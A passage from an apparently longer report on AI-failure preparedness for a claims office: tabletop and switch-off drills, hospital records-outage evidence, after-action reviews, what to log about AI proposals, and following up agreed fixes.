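| 0 | The tool has read 1,800 applications and shortlisted 240. It will email all the invitations and rejections at noon. A recruiter notices that two good former employees are not on the list. | Whether to investigate |
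| 10 | A manager points out that twice as many people applied as last year, so some good applicants were bound to miss out. | Whether this settles the matter |
| 20 | The analyst who set up the tool is on a flight until the evening. | Who else can check the settings, and who can stop the emails |
| 30 | The recruiter has reread ten rejected applications and would interview four of those people. Nobody knows why the tool rejected them. | By minute 40, whether to stop the tool |
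| 40 | The company still needs 60 people by the end of the month. | How to choose them if the tool stays off |
| 50 | The phone version of the form left the driving-licence question blank, and the tool treated every blank as "no". | What to change |

The manager's remark at minute 10 is the misleading inject. It is true, but the team has to read some of the rejected applications to test whether it explains what happened. A false statement would also work, but players who feel tricked may spend the review arguing about the script.

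The analyst should attend and stop taking part at minute 20. She can then sit with the evaluators and write down each question nobody else can answer and any wrong answer her colleagues give confidently. Her notes show what she needs to teach a deputy.

The decision at minute 40 is the hardest part, because the team will want to wait until it understands the fault, but the emails go out at noon and the analyst doesn't land until the evening. Delaying the emails by a day would do the company little harm. If it sends 1,560 rejections and later finds that many were wrong, it will have to write to those applicants again, and some may have taken other jobs. The evaluators should therefore look for a named person who gives the order, and for a team that considers which mistake would be easier to undo. They should give no credit for guessing the cause correctly.

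The facts in this case favour stopping the AI tool. Organisers who use the exercise regularly should sometimes reverse the facts, so that the suspicion proves unfounded and stopping the tool does real harm. Otherwise players will learn that the right answer in a tabletop is always to switch off the AI.

### What people say and what they can do

At minute 40, the team might answer that its six recruiters will read the applications themselves. At three minutes each, 1,800 applications take 90 hours, or 15 hours per recruiter, which is about two working days. Everyone in the room may find this reasonable, but if each application takes seven minutes, the work needs 210 hours, nearly a full week for all six recruiters. Discussion won't show which figure is right, but two recruiters could get a rough answer in an afternoon by timing themselves on 20 old applications each.

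Discussion in a tabletop exercise can expose unclear authority, missing contacts and conflicting assumptions, but the organisers should make sure somebody checks each confident answer afterwards.

| What a player says | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "We would ring the provider's emergency line." | Ring it, in the evening as well as at midday |
| "IT can stop the agent in ten minutes." | Stop it in a copy of the system, and time it |
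| "The duty manager can approve that." | Read the written authority, then ask the duty manager |
| "We would restore last night's policy table." | Restore it to a copy, and look up records with known values |
| "The handlers would go back to working by hand." | Have them settle claims without the agent, and count the correct ones |

Some of these checks take five minutes and others need a full drill, so a tabletop is a sensible place to start. ANSSI's general guidance on cyber exercises matches the tabletop format to organisations with the least mature crisis management. A more experienced organisation can still learn from one when it changes its AI, its provider or its managers. But even where a regulator accepts a paper exercise as a test, managers should not count it as evidence that their fallback works.

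No published study appears to have tested whether a tabletop on AI failure helps an organisation handle a real one. The American, French and RAND Europe accounts describe what participants discussed or concluded, but none reports how they handled a later incident. Higher scores in a second tabletop would not be enough to show a benefit, since the players may only have become better at tabletops.

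A company with several similar offices could run its own fair test of tabletop exercises. It would choose half of the offices at random to do a tabletop, then run the same unannounced simulation in all of them two months later, with evaluators who did not know which offices had rehearsed. The evaluators would mainly measure how long it took somebody with authority to stop the AI and what share of cases staff then settled correctly. A tabletop might well shorten the time taken to stop the AI without changing the share of cases settled correctly.

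The company would need more than a handful of offices to test whether the tabletop exercise made them quicker. With three offices in each group, all three rehearsed offices would be quicker than the other three one time in 20 even if the exercise had no effect. With five in each group, that chance falls to one in 252. Real results are rarely so clear-cut, so a useful study would probably need dozens of offices, or several companies willing to pool their results.

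## Switch-off drills and planned downtime

A switch-off drill makes claims handlers work by hand, whereas in a tabletop exercise their manager may only say that they would. There is no known published drill in which an organisation cut its staff off from an AI service and measured their completed work, mistakes and backlog, although companies may have run such drills privately. The nearest measured evidence comes from hospitals that lost their electronic records, an older technology that stores and passes on information but leaves most decisions to staff.

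### A day without AI at Atlassian

The closest published attempt at a switch-off drill for AI itself comes from Atlassian, a software company that also sells an AI assistant. Its *AI Play/Pause Days* describes an experiment in which about 120 people used AI as much as they could on one working day and tried to do without it on another. On the day without AI, more than 80% felt an urge to ask it something, and nearly one in four reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92% said they were more confident about when not to use it.

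These are the participants' own reports, and Atlassian gives no figures for completed work, errors or delays. It also asks other teams to avoid AI without blocking access to it, and allows exceptions for essential work. One day is short enough for people to postpone anything difficult, as the South Korean diary-keepers did. The one-in-four result is the most useful for drill organisers because, if people reach for AI that automatically, asking them to stop using it will not produce a true switch-off.

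### Two exercises in South Korea

At 2 a.m. on Sunday 13 August 2023, Severance Hospital in Seoul shut down its records and ordering systems for 90 minutes to replace its servers. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, 32 emergency patients and four emergency operations under way. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*, describe the two digital fallbacks the hospital had built. Staff could look up patients on a read-only copy of the records, and doctors could prescribe through a program inside Microsoft Teams. Staff had trained and rehearsed with the program.

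Doctors issued 22 prescriptions during the downtime, ten for medicines and the rest for laboratory tests and other examinations. On average, a nurse confirmed each one after 8 minutes 3 seconds, and the responsible department completed it 18 minutes 40 seconds after the doctor issued it. Jo and colleagues consider this no significant obstacle to care, but they don't report how long the same steps take on a normal night. The load was also light for a hospital with 2,462 beds. Doctors issued about one prescription every four minutes over the 90 minutes, too few to create a backlog. Because the hospital knew when the downtime would start, engineers could update the program's patient list just before it, which they could not do before a sudden failure.

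In a survey afterwards, 59 of the 93 staff who replied had never written or carried out a prescription by hand. Only 11 thought they could always do so unaided, 74 said they would need written guidelines, and eight said it was impossible. Nobody tested these answers, but they are a good reason to keep printed instructions at every desk.

On 3 July 2024, a related hospital, Yongin Severance, used a simulation to rehearse for a sudden system failure. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 staff sat at computers in one room and guided seven fictitious outpatients through a virtual copy of the hospital that had 317 clinical spaces and six entrances. In the scenario, the records and ordering systems had failed but the network and internal messaging still worked, so staff could use an emergency prescription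 program.

All seven patients got from registration to payment in between 25 minutes 34 seconds and 46 minutes 47 seconds, and their bills matched those from the normal system. Five facilitators rated the virtual hospital 70% ready for use and the prescription program 90%, though these scores mainly concern the software. Staff found that the program lacked the labels they normally use to tell laboratory, pharmacy and radiology orders apart. A meeting could easily have missed this fault, which would be awkward in an emergency.

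The exercise took about 70 minutes less than the hospital's conventional one in 2023, saving roughly 70 hours of staff time across 60 people. Part of the saving may come from experience, since the same people took part in both years. The rest may come from not having to walk around the building, which staff might still have to do in a real outage. Yongin Severance typically has 3,500 outpatient visits a day, so an exercise with seven patients can show that the steps fit together but not how many people the hospital could treat.

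### Four days in three Swedish emergency departments

In November 2017, a Swedish county took its health records offline for an update that was supposed to last 44 hours. The servers lacked the capacity to run the new version, and the three emergency departments were without the system for a total of 96 hours. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019) compares the breakdown with normal days, which was possible because the researchers had already planned to measure workload before and after the update.

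| Hospital | Replacement for the electronic patient list | Extra staff | Median stay, normal and during downtime | Patients per bed, normal and during downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Shared digital list, with a whiteboard in reserve | One extra team of a doctor and two nursing staff | 3 h 56 min, 4 h 15 min | 0.42, 0.48 |
| Norrköping | None | One doctor in the daytime | 3 h 34 min, 4 h 50 min | 0.71, 1.59 |
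| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor in the daytime, to sort patients by urgency | 2 h 47 min, 2 h 50 min | 0.45, 0.47 |

Norrköping, the only department without a replacement for the patient list, had by far the worst delays. This suggests that even a whiteboard helps, but the comparison can't prove it, because Linköping also brought in an extra team and Motala is small enough for staff to see most of the department at once.

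Organisers should measure staff effort as well as output. At Motala, patients stayed no longer than usual, but the share of staff who rated their workload at 4 or more out of 6 rose from 23% to 41%. At Linköping, the share rose from 28.5% to 38.4%. Norrköping was under so much pressure that it did not collect the ratings.

Norrköping's crowding figure should be treated with caution, because it more than doubled although patients arrived no faster and the median stay grew by only about a third. Either a minority of patients stayed for a very long time or staff, who were recording times on paper, noted some departures late. Late entries could also distort the results of a drill that relies on handwritten times, so an observer should time a few cases independently.

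Clinical staff had asked for a full-scale test before the update, but the organisation refused, mainly for lack of resources. Wretborn and colleagues believe such a test would probably have prevented the breakdown. They also recommend having a quick way to roll back.

### Eight hours in a London intensive care unit

King's College Hospital in London had tested its continuity plan for intensive care records from end to end. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes what happened when the records system failed without warning for eight hours. The plan gave staff offline charts on networked computers and printed copies from designated machines, and the unit kept working.

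The network failed only in places, so it took longer to work out whether the fault was in the network or the main server, and staff switched to paper late. The day shift then handed over to the night shift during the failure, and important patient information was lost. When the system came back, copying prescriptions into it took a long time, led to errors and kept the IT team from other work. The earlier tests had not revealed many of these problems. The published abstract gives no counts, so it is unclear how common the errors were or whether they harmed anyone. Lalmahomed and colleagues recommend scheduled, realistic simulations of downtime.

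Written instructions may also have little influence on what staff do in a long outage. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff at an English hospital that had lost its pathology system for three weeks. The hospital had formal guidance, but staff relied mainly on their own workarounds. It recorded no harm to patients, though staff disagreed strongly about whether a major incident could have happened.

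Many of the faults found in hospital drills are simple. Yale New Haven Health's *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready* lists emergency computers that someone had moved, stripped of parts or unplugged from backup-generator sockets. At Aspirus Health, an American hospital group, tabletop drills showed that many staff had never practised with paper records. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *When systems go dark*, the group also realised it needed duplicate and triplicate forms, because several departments have to process the same order.

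### What carries over to AI

The problems that surround the loss of other systems should also arise in AI outages. An AI service can fail in patches, as Claude did in September, and leave a manager unsure whether to switch to the manual procedure. The emergency laptop may have a flat battery, and a claims handler may go home at 5 p.m. without passing on half the facts of a claim. After the outage, someone has to enter the handwritten decisions into the system.

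The completion rates and times from the two Korean exercises do not carry over, because in both a doctor still decided what to prescribe and the emergency program passed that decision to a nurse or pharmacist. A paper form can replace a record of a policy number or an excess, but not a judgement that nobody has practised. If the claims agent has spent two years deciding whether a cracked engine part came from the collision or from wear, a box marked "cause of damage" won't help a handler decide what to write in it. A well-designed form can still prevent some mistakes, such as forgetting to subtract the excess.

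A switch-off drill also begins with a failure everyone can see. Bae and colleagues cite a German simulation closer to a silent failure, in which 20 intensive care nurses looked after actors playing patients while the organisers manipulated the patient monitors. Only about 60% of the nurses recognised that something was wrong with the equipment. An office that performs well with its AI switched off therefore still needs drills with planted errors.

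### Causing failures on purpose in software

Software companies have deliberately caused failures in their own services for years. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The practice grew into chaos engineering, in which engineers predict that a service will survive a particular failure, cause that failure, and look for signs that they were wrong. Google's regular disaster drills, called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), test people as well as machines. For example, the organisers may declare an office unreachable to see whether colleagues elsewhere can take over its work.

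Engineers limit the danger by starting with a small share of users or machines, so that a wrong prediction affects few people. Before the test, they choose a measure of normal service, such as how many viewers start a film each second, and set a limit beyond which they will stop. They also prepare the return to normal beforehand, because the failure may be hard to reverse.

An office can copy all of this, but its fallback is slower than a spare server, which can take over within seconds and do the job equally well. Handlers need time to find the forms, they get tired, and any claim they don't reach has to wait. The office should therefore expect some delay and decide beforehand how much it will allow.

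### Real work or a copy

Hospitals differ in how much risk they accept in downtime drills. Southcoast Health, an American hospital group, took its record system offline at 10 a.m. on a Wednesday without warning staff, according to This Week Health's *Leveraging DevOps for an Innovation Startup and Crisis Leadership with Jim Feen* (2026). Every leader who answered a survey wanted to repeat the exercise, but the podcast's notes don't include patient waiting times or nurses' opinions. Wretborn and colleagues cite earlier research linking crowded emergency departments with higher mortality, so leaders' approval alone doesn't show that such a drill is safe.

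AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, its advice for companies that use AI agents, tells operators to carry out the manual procedures outside production, on a system that handles no real work. This protects customers, but a copy of the system doesn't reproduce claimants calling again when nobody answers, and tests of the London plan missed problems that appeared in a real failure. An office could reasonably rehearse on a copy until the fallback works, then switch off the AI for a small part of its real work. Where an hour's delay could seriously hurt someone, the office should rehearse only on the copy.

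### A switch-off drill in the claims office

The claims office starts by choosing one service. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes an exercise that the large American hospital group designed to test everything from surgery to payroll. A first AI drill should be much narrower. The office's drill covers ordinary repair claims in one team that handles a tenth of the office's work, and it leaves out claims involving injuries or anyone stranded without transport. The organisers choose the team by lot, because a manager would be tempted to choose the best one.

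The team receives eight claims an hour and, according to the continuity plan, can settle three by hand. After four hours it should have settled 12 and left 20 waiting. When the agent comes back, the whole office has spare capacity for 20 claims an hour, so it can clear the backlog in about an hour.

The organisers then set the stop rule, with limits slightly beyond what the plan predicts, so that the drill ends early if the plan is badly wrong.

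| What the controller watches | Expected after four hours | Stop the drill if |
|---|---|---|
| Claims waiting | 20 | 25 are waiting |
| Longest wait | About two and a half hours | Any claim has waited three hours |
| Errors over £50, which a second person looks for before payment | Perhaps one | Three of any ten claims are wrong |
| The rest of the office | Working normally | A real incident begins |

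One named controller from outside the team can stop the drill without asking anyone, and any handler can ask her to. The day before the drill, engineers cut off a single account and restore it. If restoring it takes 20 minutes, the controller has to stop the drill 20 minutes before a limit is reached.

The organisers then measure the same team's normal work. For the same weekday and hours over the previous four weeks, they record how many claims the team settled, how many were wrong on a recheck, how long the oldest claim waited and how many the team postponed. They also ask handlers to rate their workload from 1 to 6, as the Swedish researchers did. Without these figures, the office, like Jo and colleagues, would have a precise time but nothing to compare it with.

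When the drill begins, engineers block the agent for the team's accounts, turn off the AI features in the team's email, browser and office software, and block public chatbots on work computers. Staff may still have chatbots on their phones, so the organisers tell handlers not to enter claim details into them and to report any slips, which will not be penalised. AI can also affect the work before it reaches the team. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* notes that banks often use it to filter, score or prioritise large volumes of activity before staff see them. If another model still sorts the claims by urgency, the organisers should switch that off for the team too or record that they left it on.

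Organisers can announce the switch-off in the first drill. In later drills, they should let some requests fail and others succeed, as in London, and time how long the team leader takes to order the change to manual work. AWS recommends written triggers for this decision to prevent a debate, such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes or a complete loss of service for five minutes. Both examples suit an outage but not a silent failure.

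The handlers then work from the fallback instructions, which must be available without the agent. AWS says the most dangerous common mistake is storing these instructions in a system that depends on the failed one. The team continues for the full four hours, even if the first hour goes well, because a backlog creates extra work. Claimants ring to ask what has happened, and handlers have to decide which claims to move forward. At least one drill should run across a shift change, which is when the London unit lost information. Four hours is reasonable for a first attempt. A study cited by Bae and colleagues found that 36 of 39 IT failures that disrupted Dutch emergency care over about 20 years were resolved within hours.

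Before returning the agent to service, engineers test it with a few claims whose correct outcomes they know. They also keep it from processing claims the team has already settled, so that none are paid twice.

The last job is to reconcile the handwritten work with the system. Severance Hospital automatically emailed each doctor the details of the prescriptions to re-enter, which was safer than relying on loose paper. The claims office can number its forms in advance, so a missing one is obvious. One person enters each decision, and another compares it with the form and the payment. If this takes five minutes a claim, the team's 12 claims would take an hour. After a four-hour outage across the whole office, 120 claims would take ten hours. The earlier formula for recovery time doesn't include this work.

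The organisers can also run the 12 claims through the agent without paying out on them, and have an experienced handler judge every case where the manual and AI decisions differ. This compares manual work with AI work on the same cases. Twelve claims are too few to give a reliable error rate for either, but if each of the ten teams does one drill, the office will have about 120.

### How often to repeat it

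AWS recommends a full drill twice a year and a tabletop exercise every quarter, though the tabletop it describes is closer to a walk-through. It gives no evidence for either interval, and most other recommendations also come without evidence. An expert quoted by Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) suggests that hospitals hold outage drills once or twice a year, while Houston Methodist, an American hospital group, has held them quarterly. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) proposes monthly planning sessions without AI for an imagined hospital. *No AI Fridays*, by a programmer, proposes that software teams switch off their coding assistants once a week, but reports no results.

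Bae and colleagues argue that their virtual hospital makes weekly training possible, though they held only one session. They also cite a study of Swiss hospital pharmacies in which staff completed 69% of tasks in one disaster exercise and 84% after training, with four months between sessions. This improvement supports repeating an exercise, but the study did not compare four months with any other interval, and staff may partly have learned what to expect from the exercise.

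*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the legal minimums for practice in some safety-critical professions. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter and pass a test every year. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to normal duty. These rules concern older automation and do not require anyone to switch it off. However, they apply to each person, whereas AWS's intervals apply to the organisation. If the claims office drills one of its ten teams each quarter, each handler gets one morning's practice every two and a half years.

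Research on pilots offers some evidence that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted the accuracy of a manual approach better than total experience did. The study was observational, so it can't show how much accuracy a pilot would lose by going another month without practice.

Gan and Gan also use a mathematical model, which supports Bainbridge's point that the most successful automation might need the most training. In their example, people and an automated checker together catch 99.3% of errors. The checker is so good that the organisation finds it cheapest to stop routine practice, and its staff then catch only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the organisation keeps more people in practice, and they catch 75.0%. These numbers depend on values Gan and Gan chose and do not describe a real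 workplace, but the incentive to stop practice is plausible.

An office can work out an interval from its own results. If speed falls by the same share each month without practice:

Months until the next drill = ln(required speed ÷ speed after the last drill) ÷ ln(1 − monthly loss)

Suppose handlers settle 30 claims an hour after a drill and the office needs at least 27. They will fall below 27 after about five months if they lose 2% of their speed a month, or after about two and a half months if they lose 4%. The same calculation would work for accuracy. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) measures loss in a similar way, but only in a computer simulation. It removes AI at intervals and divides the change in unaided performance by the time between tests. In a real office, the estimate will be rough at first.

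Retraining also takes time, so the office can't wait until performance falls to the minimum. Gan and Gan give an example in which ability falls by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to work. Staff must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37 times the ability they need, because their ability falls three times before the training helps.

No evidence yet favours quarterly AI drills over monthly or half-yearly ones. An office without measurements could start by giving each handler who does critical work one session a quarter, mostly on a copy, and space the sessions further apart if two or three rounds show no decline. It should hold an extra session whenever it changes the fallback or gives the agent a new part of the work, because handlers would then have to take over a different job from the one they were tested on.

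## Reviews after a drill or an incident

After a switch-off drill, the claims office staff hold an after-action review, in which they compare their differing memories of the morning with the timings and handwritten forms, and decide what to change. The US Army developed the method in the 1970s. According to *Enhancing your practice*, an article on debriefing in radiology, senior officers previously gave their criticism as a lecture, usually in a negative tone, and the Army came to see this as counterproductive. Under the new method, the leader asked open questions and soldiers assessed their own performance.

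### Four questions, asked twice

Reviewers establish what people expected to happen, what happened and why, then decide what to change. Suppose a team planned to settle 12 claims in a four-hour drill and settled nine. The forms show that the team's two experienced handlers priced all nine, while the two who joined after the AI agent arrived could not price any without help. This is more specific than saying the handlers are out of practice, and it gives the office a problem it can work on.

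The organisers should write down the answer to the first question before the drill, because people who know the result tend to remember having expected it. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, also has the group discuss what went well and why. A handler may have invented a better form during the morning, and nobody will keep it if the group talks only about failures.

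The team should go through the questions once on the day and again for a written report. The first session, the immediate debrief, can take 20 minutes. Handlers still remember why they rang the garage or gave up on a claim, and the team can report problems that need fixing that afternoon, such as an expired password. QIC-WD treats debriefing that helps people cope with a traumatic event as a separate practice.

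The written report might follow two weeks later, after somebody has rechecked the nine payments and read the logs. It should correct anything in the debrief that the records contradict. The report may take longer after a real AI failure. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, warns that finding the cause can take weeks, and recommends deciding before an AI system goes into service what to do with it while the cause is unknown. The immediate debrief should therefore record possible causes without choosing between them.

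Teams often neglect the fourth question. *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care* found that expert teams could usually identify the causes of good and poor teamwork, but rarely agreed on anything concrete for the next scenario. A facilitator can keep the last five minutes for that question, even if the group has more to say about the third.

### How much reviews improve performance

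Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. People who held reviews performed better than those who did not, or better than they had before. The average difference was 0.67 standard deviations (d = 0.67), where the standard deviation measures how widely results vary. Without three studies that had unusually large effects, the average was 0.54.

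Tannenbaum and Cerasoli translate an effect size of 0.67 into a 25% improvement, which matches a change in rank. The average team that holds reviews would do better than about 75% of teams that don't, instead of 50%, but it would not settle 25% more claims. If teams working by hand average three claims an hour, with a standard deviation of half a claim, an effect of 0.54 would add about a quarter of a claim an hour, or one extra claim in a four-hour drill. That is still worthwhile, since the average review lasted only about 18 minutes.

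*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect, d = 0.79. The two averages don't measure quite the same thing, because Keiser and Arthur included several kinds of training outcome. According to QIC-WD's summary, these included attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence.

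| Feature of the review | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the review to the team or the individual | Team reviews about the team: 1.20 on team performance, 0.41 on individual performance; without outliers, 0.55 and 0.41 | Helped consistently |
| Objective records, such as video | Little difference: 0.66 with audio-visual or computer aids, 0.62 without | Helped consistently |
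| A facilitator | 0.75 with one, 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Teams did best when they led their own reviews |
| A fixed structure | Seemed to help, but only one study had none | Helped in the military, made little difference in health care |

The clearest advice for the claims office is to match the review to what the office wants to improve. If it wants the team to settle more claims, the review should cover how the team divided the work. A handler who can't price a claim needs a separate session, and QIC-WD reports that reviews of individuals work better when an expert leads them.

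The evidence on facilitators is less clear. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomised study from 2026, found that teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without one. Participants still rated the guided sessions as more effective, so their opinion of a review may not reflect how much they learned from it.

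Most of this research comes from training. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples involved simulations, and many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random. The Australian Catholic University rates the quality of their meta-analysis as only modest, partly because results varied widely between studies. Neither meta-analysis covers AI failures, after which a team may have a good discussion and still not find out why the model was wrong.

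### What to record about an AI failure

The model, instructions and data behind an AI proposal may all have changed by the time of the review, so reviewers need a record made when the proposal was produced. *When the Playbook Breaks*, an article by Deloitte consultants (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), lists five things to log at a minimum: the prompts, the outputs, the agent's calls to other software, its document searches, and the identity of the user or system behind each request.

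They cover attacks, but accidents are probably more common. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. To review an accident, the office also needs to know what the handler saw and did.

| What to keep | Example from the claims office | Why the review needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The provider's exact version label | Otherwise investigators may test a newer model |
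| Instructions | The full prompt, including standing instructions | Someone may have edited them since |
| Data retrieved | The policy wording and prices the agent read, as they stood then | A log of the search won't reveal what the document contained before someone corrected it |
| Output | "Pay £900", with any calls to other software | It separates the model's error from one added later |
| What the person saw | £900 on the screen, with the excess behind a link | The handler may never have seen the warning sign |
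| The person's decision | Confirmed, changed to £400 or rejected, with any reason given | It shows whether the handler doubted the proposal |
| Times | When the proposal appeared, when the handler opened the policy and when she decided | It shows whether she decided before or after a warning |

In a planted-error drill, the office needs to record what the handler's screen showed, because the false figure may appear only there. If the office stores only the model's output, reviewers will find a correct proposal and won't be able to see what the handler missed.

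Each log entry should carry the claim number or another shared identifier. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that one piece of work may pass through several agents and programs, and that separate logs can hide how one step led to the next. They also treat these logs as sensitive data, with restricted access and a fixed retention period. The office should make that period long enough to investigate silent failures. If auditors check claims once a year and the system deletes logs after 90 days, most of the evidence will be gone before the audit.

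### When the failure does not happen again

An investigator may give the agent the same claim again and get the right answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same version can give different answers to the same question. The provider may also have changed the model, or somebody may have corrected the price list. An agent with memory will have added notes since its first answer.

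Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend relying mainly on replay, which reconstructs events from the logs without running the model again. Replay can show that the agent proposed £900 at 10.14 after reading an old policy. Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how often the agent does this.

Suppose the agent gets a particular claim wrong one time in ten. An investigator who runs the claim through it ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing no error. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she needs 29 runs, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. For the same reason, ten correct answers in a row after a repair are weak evidence that the engineers have fixed the agent. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a repair can alter behaviour elsewhere, so the engineers should also rerun the office's 500 known cases.

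When asked why it ignored the excess on a claim, the agent might reply that the excess field was blank. The model generates this answer from the text it has when asked, and it may have no access to the steps that produced the original proposal, so the explanation is a lead to follow up. The investigator can check the log for the value the agent received, then run the claim 50 times with the field blank and 50 times with it filled in. If the agent ignores the excess equally often in both sets of runs, the blank field was not the cause.

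AI summaries of the logs or the debrief need similar checks. A person should check every figure, quotation and time against the original, then read a random sample of the raw records, because a summary doesn't show what it leaves out. The records may also be unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined in one AI investigation were spoofed. The figure is second-hand, but it is a good reason to keep a copy of the logs where agents can't change it.

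### Blame and responsibility

A handler who admits that she confirms windscreen claims without opening them tells the office something the logs may not show. She is less likely to admit it if she expects a disciplinary warning. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on performance appraisals in which people who thought their ratings could lead to punishment became more defensive and shared less information. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), advises against blaming any individual for what went badly.

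The meta-analyses cannot show how much it helps to keep reviews non-punitive. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if its main purpose was learning rather than punishment, so they had no punitive reviews for comparison.

Critics of blame-free reviews fear that nobody will be held responsible. Reviewers who blame "the system" may protect the manager who ignored three requests for training as well as the handler who missed an error. A customer who lost money may reasonably want to know who made the decision.

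Just culture, an approach common in aviation and health care, tries to encourage people to speak openly about what went wrong without excusing everything they did. It usually distinguishes between honest mistakes, risky habits and recklessness. Someone who made an honest mistake gets support, and the organisation looks for what made the mistake easy. Someone with a risky habit gets coaching, and managers remove whatever rewards the habit. Discipline is for people who knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk. Reviewers often ask whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that position.

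Suppose a handler confirms a planted proposal to pay £900 on a claim with a £500 excess. If she opened the policy and misread it, the office might display the excess beside the proposed payment. If she has stopped opening policies because her manager praises whoever clears the most claims, coaching her won't help unless he also changes what he praises. If she was told last month to open every policy and had time to do so, but has been confirming whole batches unread, her conduct may be reckless.

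Planted errors make this judgement a little fairer. The controller held the payment, so no customer lost money, and reviewers can judge the employee's decision without being influenced by a bad outcome. They can also give the same claim to five of her colleagues, and if four of them confirm it too, her mistake was a common one.

The office has promised that missed planted errors will not affect anyone's pay or promotion, and it should keep that promise even in the third case. If the ordinary logs show batches of unread claims, her manager can raise that under the normal rules, without using her drill score. Breaking the promise once would probably make the next drill much less informative.

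A weakness of just culture is that the person who decides when a risky habit becomes recklessness is often a manager who set the targets or wrote the procedure. The office can reduce this problem by having someone from outside the team decide, and by applying the same three categories to managers. If the head of claims knew that half the team could not price a claim but still told the board that the fallback worked, the review should record that decision and who made it.

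### What happens to agreed fixes

A review's recommendations are useful only if somebody carries them out. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, followed up 254 recommendations from incident investigations at a Swedish university hospital. Staff had acted on 45% and not on 33%. The managers interviewed could not say whether staff had acted on the remaining 22%.

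The hospital had no proper system for recording what happened to recommendations, and many managers had changed jobs. In 41 cases the department had a new head, who had looked at the investigation before the study in only six of them. The teams spent between 12 and 150 working hours on each investigation, but longer investigations did not seem to lead to more action. An office with little time might do better to write a shorter report and spend the time saved on following it up.

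Software engineers have better tracking systems, and they finish more of the work they track. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) examined 477 incident reports from Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. Engineers had completed 72.6% of the tasks linked to those reports, compared with 61.6% of other tasks, though much of the gap arose because the other tasks were more often duplicates or invalid. The reports did not link 30% of their action items to a task or other record of work, so nobody can easily tell whether those items were done.

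The fixes also took longer than other work, with a median of 68 days compared with 29, and a quarter of them took 447 days or more. Tasks with the highest priority closed in a median of 12 hours, but they were rare, and across all tasks priority had no clear relation to how quickly they closed. Marking a fix "urgent" is therefore a poor substitute for giving it a due date. Pope and Sillito also summarise earlier research in which fixes stalled because they had no owner or got lost among too many others.

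American emergency agencies had similar problems following up on exercises and disasters. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2010), which audits the US Department of Homeland Security, found that FEMA had recorded 54 corrective actions after one national exercise but left the participating agencies to track them. GAO, Congress's auditor, later listed fixes from the 2010 and 2011 exercises that were still open in November 2014. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2020) reported that FEMA had completed reviews for only 29% of disasters from 2017 to 2019 and had no formal way to track corrective actions. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that GAO had found problems from earlier exercises persisting in the response to COVID-19. FEMA launched a tracking system in June 2022.

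Counting completed fixes doesn't show that they worked. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 articles on health-care investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one article, local managers rated 84% of 277 completed actions as having made things better or much better, but they were judging their own organisation's work.

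### From "raise awareness" to a repeat test

The drill's main finding was that half the team could not price claims without the AI. Reviewers in a hurry might respond with "raise awareness of over-reliance on AI". Nobody could object to that action, but there would be no way to tell when it was finished.

| | "Raise awareness" | A fix the office can check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Staff rely too much on the AI | Two of four handlers could not price a claim without help |
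| Owner | All managers | The claims training manager, by name, and a named deputy |
| Deadline | None | First session within four weeks, repeat test within four months |
| Action | An email and a slide | A two-hour session each month in which both handlers price old claims unaided |
| Test | How many people opened the email | 40 unfamiliar claims, with at least 36 priced to within £50 |
| If it fails | Nothing happens | The plan stops counting these handlers as manual capacity |

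The deputy is there because managers move on, as they did in the Swedish hospital. The owner also needs the authority to take two people off the queue for two hours a month. Somebody else should choose and mark the 40 claims, because the owner has an interest in the result.

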